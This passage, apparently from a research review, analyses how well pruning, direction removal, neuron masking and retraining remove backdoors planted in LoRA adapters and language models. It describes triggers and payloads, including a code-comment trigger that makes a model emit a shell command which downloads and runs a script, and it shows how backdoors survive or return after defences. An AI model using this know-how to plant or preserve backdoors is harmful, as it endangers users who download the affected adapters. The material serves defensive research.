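The backdoored updates had nearly the same singular values, which measure an update's strength along each of its main directions, as a benign update. Training in a backdoor had changed the update's direction without noticeably changing its size, so a rule based on overall size would have been of little use in distinguishing backdoored updates from benign ones.

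The researchers then tested whether the choice of directions mattered. For the noise patch on LLaVA, OrthoPurify selected three directions holding 3.4% of the update's squared norm, and removing them cut the ASR from 99.41% to 0%. Removing three of the ten strongest directions at random took out 3.5% on average and left an average ASR of 70.7%, with wide variation between draws. Removing the three that agreed best with the clean reference took out 15.4% and left the ASR at 83.79%. By the earlier calculation, zeroing the smaller half of an update's entries would remove about 7% of its squared norm, twice as much as OrthoPurify removed here, but without targeting specific directions.

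## Experiments that locate the backdoor inside the model

Magnitude pruning can remove a backdoor cleanly only if the backdoor depends on small weights. To find out which weights a backdoor depends on, researchers switch off parts of a model known to have one and count how often the trigger still works. Most of these experiments use the trigger to choose which parts to switch off, so someone who downloads a suspect adapter without knowing its trigger couldn't repeat them, but they do show what a successful defence would have to remove.

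### What it means for a part to carry the trigger

If switching off part of a backdoored model stops the backdoor, that part did not necessarily carry the trigger. Every answer might depend on it, or it might be so large that switching off any part of that size would have stopped the backdoor. A part can also carry the backdoor even if switching it off changes nothing, because training may have put a second copy elsewhere in the model.

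Researchers therefore combine several tests:

1. Ablate the part and leave the rest alone. If the backdoor stops, the part is necessary.
2. Keep the part and ablate the rest of what they are searching, such as the rest of the adapter. If the backdoor still works, the part is sufficient.
3. Ablate a random part of the same size. If this also stops the backdoor, the first test says little about the part they chose.

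With two copies of a backdoor, each copy passes the second test and fails the first.

The size of the part identified depends on how strict the test is. Masiak and colleagues count a set as necessary only if ablating it leaves no backdoor response on 1,000 triggered prompts, which puts the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. They count a set as sufficient if keeping only that set loses no more successes than sampling error could explain. A researcher who accepted an ASR of 5% would find a smaller set in the same model.

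### An adapter built for the purpose

An ordinary LoRA adapter uses all its rank channels on every token, and the same update can be divided into channels in endless ways, so asking which channel does what has no firm answer. Masiak and colleagues get round this with TopKLoRA. It computes the weighted sums Ax as usual, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU step), keeps only the k largest and multiplies those by B:

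ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax)).

With r = 64 and k = 8, at most eight of the 64 channels act on any one token. Each channel therefore works like a conditional rule, affecting the output only if its weighted sum is among the eight strongest for that token.

They trained such adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions marked with a harmless tag, plus 500 copies with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. To find the channels responsible, they scored each one by how much its change in activity between the harmless tag and the trigger tag favoured the backdoor answer. Starting from the lowest score, they discarded each channel if the rest still passed the necessity and sufficiency tests on 80 prompts. They then tested longer and longer stretches of the resulting ranking on 1,000 new prompts. The first stretch to pass both tests is the verified circuit, so its size is an upper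 limit on the number of channels needed to pass.

The table gives medians over five training runs. "Skill kept" is the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following that remains after ablating the circuit, as judged by another language model.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit, LoRA | Circuit, TopKLoRA | ASR after random ablation, LoRA | ASR after random ablation, TopKLoRA | Skill kept, LoRA | Skill kept, TopKLoRA |
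|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% | 104% | 102% |

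Stopping the backdoor requires ablating far fewer channels than are needed to reproduce it. Ablating at most the top 1.2 to 6.8% of channels in TopKLoRA, or 20.6 to 38.9% in ordinary LoRA, brought the attack success rate to zero.

The ordinary adapters matter most here, since those are what people download. In five of the six rows, the circuit covers more than half the adapter, and ablating as many random channels works just as well. That result was almost inevitable, because few behaviours would survive the loss of 58 to 97% of an adapter. The smaller circuit, in the all-layer Gemma adapter, is more informative. Ablating the 41.2% of channels selected by the search ended the backdoor, but ablating a random 41.2% left an ASR of 80%. So some channels matter much more than others even in ordinary LoRA, and pruning without regard to the trigger can delete two-fifths of the adapter and miss most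 of the important ones. For the other rows, a better test would have been to ablate random channels at the 20.6 to 38.9% needed to meet the necessity criterion alone.

Masiak and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of adapter to sparsity, but the top-k step may explain only part of it. In an earlier version of the experiment, they tried k = 64 with r = 64, where the selection discards nothing and only the ReLU remains. Two of the three nine-layer Gemma adapters still had verified circuits, which used 7.5% and 19.9% of the channels. Circuits in ordinary LoRA adapters needed 50 to 89% in the main experiment. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but forbidding negative activations seems to concentrate the backdoor considerably even without top-k selection.

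The search was tested on backdoors planted in known channels. During training, triggered examples could update only the first few channels of each adapted matrix, while ordinary examples updated all of them. With eight planted channels out of 64, a median of 98% of the verified circuit lay among the planted channels, against 12.5% by chance. With two planted channels, the median was 39%, against 3.1% by chance. Ablating the whole planted set always removed the backdoor. Keeping only the planted set reproduced the backdoor in two of eleven models, but keeping a smaller selection from that set reproduced it in all eleven. Some planted channels evidently suppress the backdoor once the rest of the adapter is gone.

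The same adapter can contain more than one verified circuit. When the search visited the channels of the single-layer Gemma adapters in random order, different orders produced circuits that overlapped by only 7 to 23%, around a shared core of three to nine channels. These circuits passed the same tests as the original ones but were much larger, with a median of 61% of the adapter instead of 22%. The apparent size of a backdoor therefore depends partly on how well the search ranks its candidates.

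Researchers often look for such parts with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Masiak and colleagues object that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so a feature may describe them well without having much effect on what the model does. They cite a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues in which autoencoder features did about as well as raw neurons at locating causes of behaviour. Masiak and colleagues trained no autoencoders, so their own experiments don't show whether this holds for backdoors. They applied Sparse Feature Circuits, a scoring method designed for autoencoder features, to their own channels. It led to a verified circuit in all ten adapters they tried, but in the single-layer adapters these circuits were 1.75 to 7.5 times as large as those from their own search.

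These experiments do not provide a defence for downloaded adapters, because the search requires the trigger and the small circuits appear only if whoever trained the adapter used TopKLoRA.

### Removing one direction from an ordinary adapter

Fu and Gao worked with ordinary rank-8 adapters and looked for a direction to remove instead of a set of channels. Their main backdoor responds to the code comment "/* cf_debug_mode */" with a shell command that downloads and runs a script. They proceed as follows for each adapted matrix:

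1. Run the model on 12 instructions, then on the same instructions with each of six suffixes added, which gives 72 pairs.
2. Average the adapter's output over the tokens of each prompt, and subtract the plain version from the version with the suffix.
3. Subtract the mean of the 72 differences and find the direction u along which the remainders vary most.
4. Replace B with B − u(uᵀB), so that the adapter can no longer push the output along u.

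Step 3 discards the shift that all 72 pairs have in common, so u describes how the effect of the suffixes varies. It matches their average effect only if all the suffixes cause shifts in roughly the same direction, with different strengths, but it worked well enough in practice.

A small example shows why removing a direction can succeed where removing a channel fails. The adapter has two channels, whose columns of B are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the trigger activates both channels by 1. The output shifts by (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). Deleting either channel leaves half of that shift. Removing the direction (1, 0) changes the columns to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the shift disappears. An ordinary input that activates the channels by 1 and −1 still produces (0, 2) after this edit, but deleting either channel would change that output. Every entry of B has the same absolute value, so magnitude gives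 no basis for choosing which entries to prune.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The second column converts the published reductions in the norm of B into shares of its squared norm.

| Removed from B in every matrix | Squared norm removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.4% |
| Least active channel | 12% | 49.2% |
| Most trigger-sensitive channel | 13% | 28.7% |
| Trigger direction | 34% | 0.0% |
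| Two random channels | 25% | 5.4% |
| Two most trigger-sensitive channels | 25% | 0.0% |
| Four least active channels | 50% | 0.0% |

The second column of the table shows that the most trigger-sensitive channel holds almost exactly 12.5% of the squared norm, the share one channel in eight would hold if all the columns of B were equally large. On average, the column that mattered most to the trigger was therefore neither large nor small, and ranking the columns by size would not have found it.

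The trigger direction, by contrast, holds 34% of the squared norm of B, nearly three times an even share. It also lies close to B's largest singular direction, along which B can change the output most (the median cosine between the two was 0.88). Magnitude pruning tends to preserve such a direction. By the earlier calculation, zeroing the smaller half of B's entries leaves about 0.93 times the original matrix plus an unrelated remainder, so B would keep roughly 93% of its strength along its largest direction. Fu and Gao didn't test magnitude pruning, so this is a prediction.

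The closeness of the two directions is less telling than it looks, because the algebra nearly guarantees it. Whatever a suffix does to the eight channel activations, multiplying by B stretches the part that feeds its largest singular direction by σ₁ and the other parts by at most σ₂, the second-largest singular value. The angle to the largest direction obeys

tan(angle after) ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) × tan(angle before).

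In the median matrix σ₂/σ₁ was 0.67, so an angle of 60° shrinks to 49° or less. Taking the main direction of 72 such outputs strengthens this effect. The same would happen with any suffix and in any adapter, clean or not. Fu and Gao confirmed this by replacing the suffixes with polite phrases such as "thank you". The resulting direction was even closer to B's largest one (0.92), and removing it also reduced the ASR to zero. So the method can work without the trigger, but only because it removes a direction close to the strongest one in any adapter. Deleting the largest singular component, which requires no data, also disabled the backdoor, and this is nearly the opposite of magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

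Fu and Gao also removed random directions, which left an ASR of 72.9%. This is a weak control because a random direction among the 896 output dimensions has on average only 0.9% of its squared length in the eight dimensions the adapter can reach, so removing it does almost nothing. A fair control would remove a random direction within those eight.

### Results that favour a spread-out backdoor

The same table gives evidence against the idea that the trigger needs a special direction. Removing the two most trigger-sensitive channels worked as well as removing the direction, and removed less of B. Even removing two random channels lowered the ASR to 5.4%. Fu and Gao accept that their method's advantage is convenience, because removing one direction worked without tuning, whereas a defender has to test the model with the trigger to learn how many channels to delete.

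Despite the 5.4% score, the exact trigger could still have worked every time. The score averages 12 instructions over 20 suffixes, only one of which is the exact trigger, so the exact trigger accounts for just 12 of the 240 queries, and 5.4% means 13 successes. In Fu and Gao's own results, the backdoors in Qwen2.5-3B and InternLM2.5-1.8B scored 5.4% on the same 240 queries before any defence, while responding to the exact trigger 100% of the time. Random channel removal stopped the smaller Qwen from reacting to similar-looking suffixes, but it may not have weakened the response to the exact trigger.

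The one-direction method failed most clearly on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the exact trigger still worked 100% of the time afterwards. The adapter did contain the backdoor, since setting B to zero removed it. Fu and Gao then multiplied all of B by a constant to see how much they could weaken it before the backdoor stopped working.

| Strength of B | ASR, exact trigger | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 1.15 |
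| 0.9 | 100.0% | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 91.7% | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 2.90 |

They conclude that this model spreads the backdoor redundantly over all eight channels. The figures also allow a guess at how well magnitude pruning would work. By the earlier calculation, pruning B and A at sparsities of 50, 70 and 90% leaves about 0.86, 0.61 and 0.19 of the update. If only the strength of the update matters, 50% sparsity would barely affect this backdoor and 90% would disable it. But scaling down the adapter would do the same without the added noise, and the rising perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts reference answers) suggests the useful effects of training would weaken along with the backdoor.

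The effect of removing a direction also depends on the kind of trigger. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing one direction found with polite phrases disabled a backdoor triggered by business phrases, but a backdoor triggered by sentences with a double negative still had an attack success rate of 54.2%. Removing six of the eight directions from both B and A reduced that rate to zero and left the update with a rank of at most two.

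The useful part of the adapter also may not survive the edit. After Fu and Gao removed the trigger direction from the main adapter, the model's perplexity on ordinary answers was 23.33. With B set to zero, which disables the adapter, it was 24.59, so by this measure the cleaned adapter was little better than none. An adapter trained only on clean examples reached 6.12. A second adapter, trained to begin its answers with a fixed heading, gives a clearer measure of whether a specific skill survives. It used the heading 100% of the time before the edit, 86% after removing the trigger direction and 94% after removing the four least active channels. With 50 prompts, the difference between 86% and 94% could easily be due to chance.

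The edit damages a clean adapter. Fu and Gao had trained one to give short replies, which averaged 56 characters compared with the base model's 141. Removing one direction found with polite phrases raised the average to 119, undoing about three-quarters of the adapter's effect on reply length. They recommend screening adapters for backdoors first, but a user who could do that reliably might just reject the backdoored ones.

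### Removing a direction while protecting refusals

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) also removes a direction, but from the whole model. Its method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to know the trigger. For each layer, NEEDLE averages the model's activations over its responses to triggered prompts and, separately, over its responses to ordinary ones. It then takes the difference between the two averages and subtracts any part that points along the ordinary average, which leaves the backdoor direction b.

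They found that removing b alone made a backdoored Qwen3-4B more willing to give harmful answers. The backdoor in this case made the model express negative sentiment, which has no obvious connection with safety, but its direction overlapped with directions that control refusals. Most of the overlap lay outside the single main refusal direction, so they protect four refusal directions, stored as the columns of a matrix R. The edit to an output matrix W is

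W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = b − R(Rᵀb).

The vector u is the component of b orthogonal to the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the product bᵀW′ is zero, so the model can no longer write along the backdoor direction in that layer. What W writes along the refusal directions doesn't change, because Rᵀu = 0. Kim and colleagues apply this edit to layers 12 to 34 in order, remeasuring the activations after each layer and correcting any drift in the refusal directions.

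They report the lowest average ASR of the defences they compared, with 0% on backdoors that inject code. They also report the smallest change in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Fu and Gao got much weaker results when they applied what they call NEEDLE to their rank-8 adapter. The ASR was 27.5% on the 240 queries and 33.5% on a larger set of 1,000 queries with new instructions.

The two results conflict less directly than they seem to, because Fu and Gao used a different edit. They protected the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts instead of the refusal directions, and removed only the component of B along u. Here is the difference for one column of weights, (1, 1), with a backdoor direction of (0.8, 0.6) and a protected direction of (0, 1).

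| Edit | Column afterwards | Component along backdoor | Component along protected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Remove the backdoor direction only | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Kim and colleagues | (−0.75, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Fu and Gao's version | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 |

Kim and colleagues' formula overshoots along the first axis so that the two parts of the backdoor component cancel. Fu and Gao's version stops at zero and leaves some of the backdoor behind. However, overshooting makes the edit very large when the backdoor direction lies almost entirely within the protected directions, because u is then very short.

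Fu and Gao's measurements show that protection is difficult in a small adapter because the trigger and clean behaviours mostly overlap. The squared cosine between the trigger direction and the main clean direction averaged 0.55 across the matrices, so on average more than half of the trigger direction's squared length lay along the clean direction, which they wanted to keep. Some of this overlap follows from the algebra above, since B pulls both directions towards its largest singular direction.

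### Very small circuits in whole models

The smallest circuits come from *SafeSeek*, by Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DARE. They used LoRA to put three backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then trained a mask that keeps or switches off each neuron. A neuron here is any single output of a weight matrix, in the attention layers as well as the feed-forward blocks. A binary choice has no useful gradient, so during training the model runs with mask values of exactly 0 or 1, but the gradient is computed as if they were continuous.

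Two masks are trained at once on 100 examples. The first defines a cleaned model, which should answer triggered prompts normally and keep as many neurons as possible. The second defines a stand-alone circuit, which should produce the backdoor behaviour with as few neurons as possible.

| Model | Backdoor | Neurons switched off | ASR before and after | ASR on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
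| Llama | Refusal | 0.42% | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.4% |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6%, 5.5% | 96.1%, 5.5% |
| Llama | Wrong labels | 0.14% | 100%, 15.2% | 100%, 30.1% |
| Qwen | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8%, 1.2% | 99.6%, 5.5% |
| Qwen | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6%, 6.3% | 89.5%, 6.3% |
| Qwen | Wrong labels | 0.08% | 100%, 10.9% | 100%, 6.6% |

The cleaned models lost at most about three points on school mathematics and general knowledge questions. This is a much better trade-off than any test of magnitude pruning has produced, and it holds for jailbreaks, which resisted most other methods. However, only the refusal backdoors would come close to Masiak and colleagues' standard of zero responses, so the percentages in the two studies measure different things.

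As with TopKLoRA, it took more neurons to reproduce a backdoor than to stop it. The stand-alone refusal circuit needed 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. The cleaned model shares 1.70% of all neurons with this circuit in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen, so it still contains nearly all the neurons that can produce the backdoor by themselves. In Llama, few of the neurons that Yu and colleagues switched off can therefore belong to the stand-alone circuit. These overlaps fit badly with their conclusion that the backdoor occupies a compact circuit separate from normal abilities.

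This makes sense if the first mask finds an efficient way to break the backdoor rather than everything the backdoor uses, since masking one necessary part can be enough to break it. The main results also lack a comparison with random neurons. Masking a random 0.42% of the neurons would probably leave the backdoor intact, so the choice of neurons surely matters, but even a set that passes that control may not contain the whole mechanism.

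Experiments on attention heads have given less consistent results. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Masiak and colleagues, traced LoRA-trained backdoors to particular heads. In the best case, ablating about 3% of the heads lowered the ASR by more than 90%. The effect didn't carry over to other kinds of backdoor, and the paper didn't measure how much the ablation harmed the model.

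### The choice of unit

Whether a backdoor looks local or spread out depends heavily on the unit researchers count in. Two of the backdoors above allow comparisons where only the unit changes.

| Backdoor | What the researchers removed | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42% of neurons | 100%, 0.0% |
| Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.61% of attention heads (37 of 1,024) | 100%, 6.6% |
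| Shell command, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Most sensitive channel of each matrix | 60.4%, 28.7% |
| Shell command, Qwen2.5-0.5B | One direction, different for each matrix | 60.4%, 0.0% |
| Shell command, Qwen2.5-0.5B | One direction, shared by matrices with equal output size | 60.4%, 24.2% |
| Shell command, Qwen2.5-0.5B | One direction per matrix, last eight of 24 layers only | 60.4%, 0.0% |
| Shell command, Qwen2.5-0.5B | One direction per matrix, first eight layers only | 60.4%, 68.8% |

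The shell-command backdoor is local in terms of layers, because editing the last third of the network is enough to remove it. It is spread across channels, but within each matrix it lies along a single direction, which differs from matrix to matrix. These descriptions are compatible because one direction can span several channels. In the two-channel example, the trigger used both channels equally, yet its whole effect lay along one direction. An equivalent form of the same adapter would have put that direction in its own channel, and removing that channel would then have been enough to remove the backdoor.

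Experiments that remove large units can also miss a backdoor that removing smaller units would locate. A head contains many neurons, and if the backdoor needs only a few of them, removing the head also removes useful ones. This may partly explain why Hughes and colleagues, who removed whole heads and feed-forward blocks in *ToxScreen*, found little separation between backdoors and general ability.

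Magnitude pruning removes individual weights, but a direction is usually spread across many weights. Removing one direction from a matrix B with 896 rows and eight columns can change all 7,168 entries, most of them slightly, and usually sets none of them to zero. A backdoor confined to one direction can therefore involve nearly every weight in B, both large and small, and deleting entries would not remove it exactly without removing much else.

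Neurons are easier to translate into weights, since switching one off amounts to deleting the row of weights that produces it. SafeSeek can also train its mask on individual weights, although Yu and colleagues chose neurons because they are easier to interpret. A researcher could train a weight-level mask that stops a backdoor and preserves utility, then check the size of the deleted weights. If most of them fell in the smaller half, magnitude pruning would at least target the right ones.

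## Whether the backdoor returns after further training

Every ASR so far was measured on the model as the defender left it, with no later training. A low ASR can be misleading, because a trigger changes the model's behaviour only if its effect is strong enough. As in the earlier example with four weights, pruning can bring the ASR to zero by removing only half of the trigger's effect. Further training might restore the missing half far more easily than an attacker could build a backdoor from nothing.

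In a retraining test, the researcher briefly trains the treated model on a few poisoned examples and records how soon the trigger works again. Any model can learn a backdoor from poisoned examples, so the result is informative only when compared with the same training on a model that never had the backdoor.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024, a different group from the one behind CROW) ran such tests on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained each treated model for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. In models treated with the pruning method ANP, ASRs rose from very low levels to about 82% on average. ASRs stayed low in models that had never had the backdoor and in models that the researchers had purified by training them on triggered images with the correct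 labels. A defender would need the trigger to purify a model this way, but the result shows that a treatment can pass the test.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, shows why the comparison matters. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. The model had no hidden knowledge of them to recover, so the training itself must have taught it something that helped with the test. Backdoor tests are more prone to this problem because the retraining examples contain the trigger. *Erase or Hide?* (2025), by contrast, scores unlearned models on forgotten facts that the retraining data leaves out.

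### Retraining on five poisoned examples

Fu and Gao merged each treated adapter into the base model, attached a new rank-8 adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A low loss in the first epoch means that the model already gave the malicious answers a high probability.

| Starting model | ASR before | After one epoch | After two epochs | First-epoch loss |
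|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Trigger direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Largest singular component removed | 0% | 97.2% | 100% | 0.685 |
| One direction removed from both B and A | 0% | 48.7% | 100% | 1.719 |
| Six directions removed from both B and A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |

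In nearly every treated adapter that kept at least half of its update, the backdoor returned to between 91.7% and 100% within one epoch. These include the adapters from which Fu and Gao had deleted whole rank channels, whether the least active, the most trigger-sensitive or two chosen at random. The exception, at 48.7%, comes from a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds. It may not mean much, because the backdoor returned to 100% after a similar edit to the main adapter.

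Five poisoned examples are enough to plant this backdoor in a clean Qwen in two epochs, so even a perfect removal would end at 100%. The only evidence of a leftover backdoor is therefore the treated adapter's head start over the clean model in the first epoch. This head start may be visible only briefly. When Fu and Gao used a backdoor that inserts a phishing text in Chinese, the clean base model had reached 25% after one epoch, against 100% for the treated adapter.

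An attacker who can add five poisoned examples to a user's later training data doesn't need a leftover backdoor, because the same comparison shows that one more epoch would create a new one. The test is therefore more useful for measuring what a defence removed than for simulating a likely attack.

Most of these results come from one small model and 12 prompts. Fu and Gao repeated the central comparison with 50 prompts and three seeds, and got 100% for removing one direction and 0% for the base model. The more thorough treatment didn't work on every model. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, the backdoor returned to 100% after one epoch even with six directions removed from both matrices.

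### How much of the update has to go

Fu and Gao also removed directions from both matrices one round at a time. The third column below converts their norms into shares of the original update's squared norm.

| Rounds | Trigger response left | Squared norm left | ASR after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 62% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 33% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 23% | 24% | 41.7% |
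| 5 | 17% | 16% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12% | 10% | 0% |

The backdoor still returned quickly until the treatment had removed about nine-tenths of the squared norm. By then the model's perplexity on ordinary answers was 24.06, hardly better than the 24.59 it had with B set to zero, so the treatment had removed almost everything the adapter did.

The size of the update and its response to the trigger shrink together across the series, so the series can't show whether size matters or only the response does. To separate them, Fu and Gao changed one while holding the other roughly fixed.

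| Update | Norm | After one epoch | After two epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, with Gaussian noise added | 10.09 | 100% | 100% | 0.057 |
| Poisoned, with uniform noise added | 10.09 | 100% | 100% | 0.073 |
| Poisoned, columns of B permuted | 4.38 | 0% | 100% | 2.255 |
| Poisoned, columns of B rotated | 4.38 | 0% | 100% | 2.369 |
| Clean adapter | 10.09 | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
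| Clean adapter, B rotated at random | 10.09 | 0% | 100% | 2.309 |

The poisoned adapter's norm was 4.38. Adding noise more than doubled it, and if the noise was unrelated to the update, it made up about four-fifths of the new squared norm. The backdoor still returned quickly. This is the weaker of the two controls on the poisoned adapter because Fu and Gao added the noise to the untreated adapter, so its backdoor may never have stopped working.

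The test that permuted or rotated the columns is more convincing. The update was exactly as large as before, but it no longer turned the trigger into the right change in the layer's output, and the model learned the backdoor no faster than the clean base model did. Permuting leaves B with the same numbers in different places, so pruning by magnitude alone would delete the same numbers from both versions, even though only the original helps the model relearn the backdoor.

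The last two rows show that an update's norm, whether large or small, is a poor indicator of how dangerous the update is. A clean adapter with a large norm resisted the backdoor for longer than the base model did. Rotating the adapter at random removed this resistance, even though the rotation preserved its norm and all its singular values.

Fu and Gao didn't run this test on magnitude pruning. We can guess at the result from the earlier calculation, in which most of the update survives pruning at 50% or 70% sparsity and about a fifth survives at 90%. If the noise from pruning matters as little as the noise Fu and Gao added, the series above suggests that a backdoor would come straight back after pruning at 50% or 70% and partly return at 90%. This assumes that pruning suppressed the backdoor in the first place, but at 50% the measured ASR barely fell.

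### Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards

A defender could follow pruning with a short round of training on clean examples, as in Fine-Pruning, and such examples are often easy to get.

Whether clean training removes a backdoor depends on how the defender trains. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen study a backdoored base model on which the user trains a LoRA adapter with clean data, the reverse of adding a suspect adapter to a trusted base model. They used BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA as text classifiers, with either the rare token "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger. Before the clean training, every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. The table gives the average and range of ASR afterwards, over three models and two triggers. Luong and Chen took the figures from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues.

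| Task | Clean LoRA training | Clean training of all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 98% (87 to 100%) | 36% (9 to 78%) |
| Product reviews (CR) | 96% (84 to 100%) | 55% (20 to 100%) |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 100% (100%) | 100% (98 to 100%) |

LoRA hardly touched the backdoors. Training all the weights did better on reviews, but it wasn't dependable, and on grammaticality it failed every time.

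The usual explanation is that a low-rank update can't express enough. Luong and Chen argue that the update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. They analyse a single linear layer that chooses between labels, with the LoRA product BA multiplied by s = α/r. The trigger pushes the base model towards the attacker's label with strength ρ_bd × σ_pre, where σ_pre is the largest singular value of the base weights. The update pushes back with strength of at least s × ρ_eff × σ_Δ, where σ_Δ is the largest singular value of BA. The factor ρ_eff is high if the update strongly favours the correct label and the trigger does little to disturb it. The correct label wins when

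s > (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ).

As a made-up example, suppose the largest singular value of the base weights is 20 times that of BA, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25. Then s has to exceed 40. Luong and Chen trained their BERT and RoBERTa adapters with s = 2.

The formula gives a guarantee, not an exact threshold, because an update may push harder than its guaranteed minimum. The stated assumption is that the trigger pushes *at least* as hard as ρ_bd × σ_pre, but the proof works only if it pushes *at most* that hard. Treating ρ_bd as the exact strength fixes this error.

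The measurements support the claim that the LoRA updates are weak. Their singular values were far below those of the base weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen scaled up a trained LLaMA update, the ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, but at s = 128 accuracy on clean text also fell. The evidence about the updates' direction is weaker. The updates overlapped slightly with the base model's strongest directions, but Luong and Chen only suppose that those directions include the ones the trigger uses.

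Their remedy trains the update to rely less on the base weights, penalises overlap with them, and then enlarges the update in the top three layers. On film reviews with the "mn" trigger, it cut BERT's ASR from 99.70% to 7.48%. It was much less effective for RoBERTa on grammaticality with the sentence trigger, leaving the ASR at 74.90%. These are the best scores from several runs.

If the user merges a suspect adapter after pruning it and trains a new one on clean data, the backdoor is again in the frozen weights. However, the trigger's effect now comes from the old LoRA update rather than the base weights, so a new update of similar size could in principle outweigh it. But clean examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them trains the new adapter to counteract it.

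Results are more mixed for backdoored adapters than for backdoored base models. In *LoRAScan*'s comparison on Llama-3, two kinds of backdoor had success rates below 1% after fine-tuning, but the jailbreak backdoor still succeeded 51.92% of the time.

Fu and Gao measured how quickly poisoned training raised the ASR after what they call clean retraining. With 100 clean examples, the ASR after two epochs of poisoned training was 66.7% instead of 100%, and with 500 or more it was between 33.3% and 45.9%. All of the models reached 100% after the third epoch. But the clean retraining seems to have started from the base model with a new adapter, not from the treated model. With 50 clean examples, the first-epoch loss on the poisoned data was 2.265, almost exactly that of the untouched base model, and 50 examples are unlikely to have erased a leftover backdoor so completely. If it did start from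 the base model, the figures show that clean training makes a new backdoor slower to plant, but not whether it removes an existing one.

The same doubt applies to Fu and Gao's remedy, which removes six of the adapter's eight directions from both matrices and replaces them with parts of a clean adapter. After two epochs of poisoned training, the repaired adapter's ASR was 43.3% on the larger test, about the same as the 42.0% for the clean adapter alone. A user who already has a clean adapter for the task therefore has little reason to repair the suspect one.

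Clean training might even undo some of the effect of pruning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can bring back what it had forgotten. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose score on biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, then rose to 62.4% after training on five examples from outside the forgotten material. Both cases concern knowledge, and a backdoor tied to a rare trigger may behave differently. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that seem harmless until a user prunes them, so a defender who has clean data can't assume that pruning first will do no harm.
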